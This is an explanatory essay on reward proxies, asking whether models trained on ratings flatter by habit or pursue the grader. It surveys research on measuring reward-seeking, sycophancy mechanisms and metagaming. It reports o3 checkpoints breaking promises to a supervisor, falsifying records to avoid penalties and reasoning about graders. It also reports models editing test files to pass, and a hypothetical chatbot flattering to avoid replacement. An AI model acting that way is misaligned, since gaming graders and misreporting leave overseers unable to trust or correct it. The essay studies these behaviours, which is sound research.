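The length-penalty experiment is the most direct evidence for the second view. Answers got shorter as planned, but they also became more confident and less accurate. The medical rubric results support it too, because training still produced answers that the checking models rated lower, even though the strong judge made far fewer marking errors.

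But the strong judge also cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in both subjects, compared with the weak one. Ties made the hotel recommendations more accurate when irrelevant details were misleading, and rubrics based on a statement of the evidence withstood every attack on the 45 hardest tasks. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested a second published correction and found that quality still improved for four of the five reward models.

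These more successful corrections mostly added new information about the target, such as more accurate verdicts, pairs known to be equally good, or an account of what the evidence supports. A length penalty can help when length is the main error, but it adds no information about quality. Unfortunately, such information is scarcest for the questions where developers rely on impressions.

In the invented example, if the developer also cancelled the points for confidence, only quality would remain and the careful answer would win. That works only if the reward has no other errors. Suppose it also gives points for agreeing with the user. A flattering answer scores 3 for quality, 2 for length, 2 for confidence and 4 for agreement, while the other answers score 0 for agreement. The flattering answer earns 11 points under the original reward and 9 after the length penalty, and loses both times.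 Once the developer has corrected for both length and confidence, it wins with 7 points against the careful answer's 6, and its quality is lower than that of the answer that won under the original reward.

None of these experiments followed a model through a long series of corrections, so they don't show which pattern is more common. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing each correction on at least two starting models and measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. This would reveal both overconfident and flattering answers. A shift to an unmeasured cue would show up only as a fall in quality, which the developer would need an independent way to measure.

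## Whether a system trained on a proxy comes to pursue it

When developers penalize long answers, a model may start giving overconfident ones instead. Training would produce this shift even in a model with no aims, because it strengthens whatever scores well under the new reward, so the shift doesn't show that the model was pursuing the reward. To find out whether a model pursues a proxy, researchers have to see what it does when its circumstances change and training isn't adjusting it.

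### Three reasons a model might flatter

Suppose training on ratings has produced a chatbot that praises every poem people show it.

The flattery could be a habit. Praise earned high ratings, so training strengthened whatever in the network produced praise after a poem. The model would then praise a poem without predicting how the reply will be rated, just as people say "fine, thanks" without working out which answer would please the listener most.

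Praise from a system trained on ratings could serve a goal. In that case, the network represents the rating, or the grader who gives it, and produces praise because it predicts that praise will get a high rating.

A system could also pursue the proxy as a means to some other end. For example, a chatbot that aimed to stay in use would have a reason to earn good ratings, since developers replace models that do badly.

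All three chatbots write the same praise during training. Their behavior should differ if they get new information, for instance from something they read, without being retrained on new ratings.

| New information | Habit | Goal of high ratings | Ratings as a means of staying in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader now prefers blunt criticism | Still flatters | Becomes blunt | Becomes blunt |
| A high rating is on offer for behaviour that will get the model withdrawn | No particular response | Takes the rating | Gives up the rating |
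| Nobody will rate this conversation | Still flatters | Unclear | Flatters only if that still helps it stay in use |

The offer in the second row comes from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* by Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), who call such offers "honest tests". They also acknowledge that it is unclear what a reward-seeking model would do when no reward is available. It might act as if it could still be in training.

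The same network could flatter out of habit in casual conversation and predict a grader's verdict in a programming task. Selective behaviour also does not prove that a system has a goal. The simulated therapy chatbot that encouraged only its vulnerable users may have had a habit triggered by signs of vulnerability.

### The case against assuming a goal

Training selects for reward, but the resulting system doesn't necessarily seek reward, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) show in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A bottle cap holds water in because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap isn't trying to do anything. Evolution selected plants for passing on their genes, and they don't try to do anything either. Evolution selected humans for the same thing, and they do pursue goals, but many decide not to have children.

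Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. Whether a chatbot does this depends on the network's internal workings, so its behaviour can provide evidence but can't answer the question conclusively.

According to Mallen and Shlegeris, some people also object to predictions that AI systems will pursue reward by saying that "reward is not the optimization target". In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, but the network never receives the reward. If a model praises a user's poem and earns a high score, the adjustment strengthens the computations that led to the praise, which may have been about the poem and encouraging its author. A prediction about ratings gets stronger only if it was already helping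 to produce the answer.

Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to the red objects, and we can't tell which from its training. Similarly, if praise always pleases both the poet and the grader, ratings can't distinguish a model that aims to please the grader from one that aims to please poets.

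The objection about what reward does is weaker for language models than for a robot that starts with no knowledge. A language model learns about graders and reinforcement learning from text before it is trained with rewards, so predictions about the grader may help produce its answers from the start of reward training.

### How selection could produce a goal

Mallen and Shlegeris start from the same mechanism, in which a pattern of computation gains influence over a model's behaviour to the extent that it produces behaviour that causes training to select it. They describe three kinds of pattern that could be selected as strongly as possible in a simple model of training. The first aims at reward or something closely tied to it. The second aims at a result of being selected, such as power after release. The third is a patchwork of narrow motivations, each useful in certain situations. These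 roughly match the goal, instrumental and habit readings, though a patchwork can include small goals as well as fixed routines. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to mean a description that helps predict behaviour, a looser standard than the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues require.

The main argument that training on a proxy produces a goal rather than a habit is that a goal works in more situations. Suppose each grader gives 1 point for the tone it prefers and 0 for any other. If every grader prefers flattery, a model that habitually flatters earns 1 on average, while a model with the goal of pleasing each grader, which identifies the grader's taste correctly 95% of the time, earns 0.95. If 30% of graders prefer bluntness, the first model earns 0.7 and the second still earns 0.95. But a model with two habits, bluntness in code reviews and flattery elsewhere, could earn 1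 if the blunt graders judged all the code reviews and nothing else, and the model could recognize a code review.

The two sides therefore differ mainly about the conditions of training:

- If models already predict what graders want when training begins, reward can strengthen those predictions. If they don't, it strengthens whatever else produced the answer.
- If tasks and graders vary a great deal, a general aim has an advantage. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that developers may use so few kinds of reward that a patchwork is enough.
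- Training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. Many current models probably finish training without trying some kinds of cheating that would have paid.
- The order of events may matter. A model that gets caught using a clumsy trick early on may never try a subtler version that would have worked. If training often goes this way, Mallen and Shlegeris concede, their approach won't predict much.

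A single general aim may also take up less of the network than many separate habits, but habits are quicker to use because the system doesn't have to work out what the grader will reward. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the approach leaves out how a model's own reflection might change its motivations.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

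If a model flatters out of habit, telling it that the grader's preferences have changed shouldn't affect its behaviour much. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, used this idea to measure reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented some claim about the grader as true. They mention that Marks and colleagues (2025) had used similar documents to give a model beliefs about what reward models prefer, and that the model then acted on those beliefs. So a model can act on information about what earns reward without first being rewarded for the behaviour.

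But a model that adopts a grader's preference may have inferred that users share it. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials, so they set the grader against someone else. They trained two copies of each model. One read that the grader preferred a coding style *f* and that users preferred the opposite, and the other read the reverse. If *R* is how often each copy then used style *f*,

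$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader likes } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users like } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The team conveyed these preferences through documents because models that read them in a prompt sometimes recognized the test. One such model chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

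To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

The team then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices between the other parties changed much less, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

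In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
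|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced similar rates in both copies.

This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's behaviour depended on what it predicted the grader would reward. It doesn't show whether pleasing the grader was an end in itself or a means, because the measurement doesn't distinguish between them. The evidence of an increase comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it. Exposure to so much text about honesty may also have had side effects, since both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before.

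The same test could be used to study flattery. One copy of a chatbot could read that graders reward praise and users want criticism, and the other could read the reverse. In the comments on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum post about the work, the team agreed that the technique could be used to study sycophancy but said they had hardly explored such uses.

### Models that reason about the grader

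Some models write about their graders without any special documents. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The late o3 checkpoint decided to disregard the user. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

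*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traced this reasoning through o3's reinforcement learning. It became more common even in a test where the total amount of reasoning hardly changed, and the model increasingly searched its working environment for a grader. It was rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

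A model's written reasoning is ambiguous evidence of its goals. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that in their tests it didn't directly reveal why the model misbehaved, and that it may be hard to tell whether a model treats reward as an end or as a means. Changing the network directly can be more informative. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, though that alone doesn't make it a goal.

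### Habits that ignore the evidence

In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2026) argues that much of the annoying behaviour people see in everyday use is reflex. Claude Fable 5 has verbal tics that probably once pleased an AI judge. If a user objects to one of these phrases, the model can explain accurately why it doesn't work on this person, and then use it again. A model that aimed to please the user, or even to make a judge think the user was pleased, should stop using it.

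These are one user's impressions, not an experiment. In the comments, a researcher who had worked on the belief tests objected that models often cheat in ordinary coding work too. nostalgebraist accepts that models sometimes adapt to what they think a grader wants, but suggests they do so mainly when a task looks graded. When nostalgebraist gave a model a numerical score to improve, it raised the score in ways that missed the point. When the model was given the scoring criteria as a description of what was wanted, it used better judgment. Others could test this by presenting the same tasks both ways.

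In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism of sycophancy inside the networks of three chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice science questions that a chatbot answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user named a wrong answer, as in "I believe the answer is (B)".

To find where the opinion took effect, the researchers ran each question with and without it. They copied the network's internal state, one layer at a time, from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and checked whether the right answer came back. In the Llama model, the opinion was already having an effect around layer 12, but the network's answer was set only after layer 16. The opinion therefore biases which answer the network retrieves.

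In that model, a few attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text, carried the opinion. Switching off some of them removed most of the sycophantic answers and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions that didn't include an opinion. In the Mistral and Gemma models, more heads carried it.

Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when Llama answered trivia questions in its own words, so these heads don't just track the letter of a multiple-choice answer. But when the user asked only "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the model's first answer and promoted another.

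This looks more like habit than pursuit of approval. The stated opinion makes one answer easier to retrieve, so the mechanism can work without predicting what the user would like to hear. The two kinds of pressure also work through separate mechanisms, which counts somewhat against a single aim of agreeing with people. Still, Chen and colleagues were tracing the opinion, not looking for a prediction of approval, which could exist elsewhere in the network. Their questions mostly called for a single letter, which leaves little room for planning. Praise for a poem, or sycophancy in a much larger model, could work differently.

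### When cheating spreads

A habit can also spread to settings where nobody rewarded it. OpenAI rewarded playful language in one ChatGPT personality, and mentions of goblins spread to the others, but this does not show that the model had mentioning goblins as a goal.

Højmark and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), among others, for the finding that training a model on overt reward hacking can increase misconduct on unfamiliar prompts. One explanation is that people who cheat in the model's training text often misbehave in other ways, so a model that learns to cheat may also learn the other misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues favour the explanation that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues likewise propose that a model can learn a general strategy of treating the evaluator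 as separate from the task.

Changing the training instructions to permit the behaviour that the reward encourages can partly prevent the spread. The model then earns the reward without disobeying anyone. This effect fits the association account, since permitted behaviour isn't really cheating. It also fits the other explanation, because the grader's approval no longer conflicts with the developer's instructions.

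Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provide clearer evidence. They learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models their belief test, using one of the same harmless questions of coding style. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. A habit of editing test files wouldn't make a model adopt whatever style it has read that graders like, and the documents never mentioned editing tests. So the gpt-oss model, at least, seems to have learned something more general than how to edit test files.

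Sensitivity to graders doesn't always come with wider misconduct, though. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on o3's training checkpoints and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning, although reasoning about graders had increased. Successful reward hacking had been very rare in that stretch of training, so o3 may have had too little of it for misconduct to spread. Mallen and Shlegeris also mention a model trained by Anthropic researchers that pursued reward hacks in coding but behaved well in chat.

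### What each reading predicts after a correction

Suppose developers notice that their chatbot flatters poets and train it to give honest criticism of poems. If the flattery is a habit, it should fade for poems and perhaps for short stories, but the chatbot may still overpraise business plans. Developers could look for remaining flattery in situations that resemble the original ones.

If the chatbot aims at high ratings, it may learn only that this grader likes honest criticism. It could then be honest about business plans too, as long as the same grader seems to be judging. With users who reward comfort, it could go back to flattery or please them in a way that nobody has corrected, such as leaving out bad news. If it values ratings as a means of staying in use, it should be honest wherever it expects its answer to affect whether it stays in use, and its behaviour elsewhere will depend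 on its other aims. A test on more poems would give the same result in every case.

Mallen and Shlegeris consider models that seek reward, or something close to it, more controllable in one sense, because they seem fairly likely to keep following whatever incentives they face after release. By contrast, a habit learned in training may persist long after the incentive has gone. But a model that seeks reward is only as good as the grader it expects, and graders often can't check the questions on which developers most need honest answers.

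It is also hard to tell whether a correction has removed a goal. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, o3 could falsify records to avoid a penalty. At the end of its reinforcement learning, it did so 95.2% of the time, and its reasoning referred to graders or oversight in 54.9% of samples. In the released o3, after safety training, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about graders, and the researchers don't yet know which. In another test, an impossible programming task, references to graders or oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.
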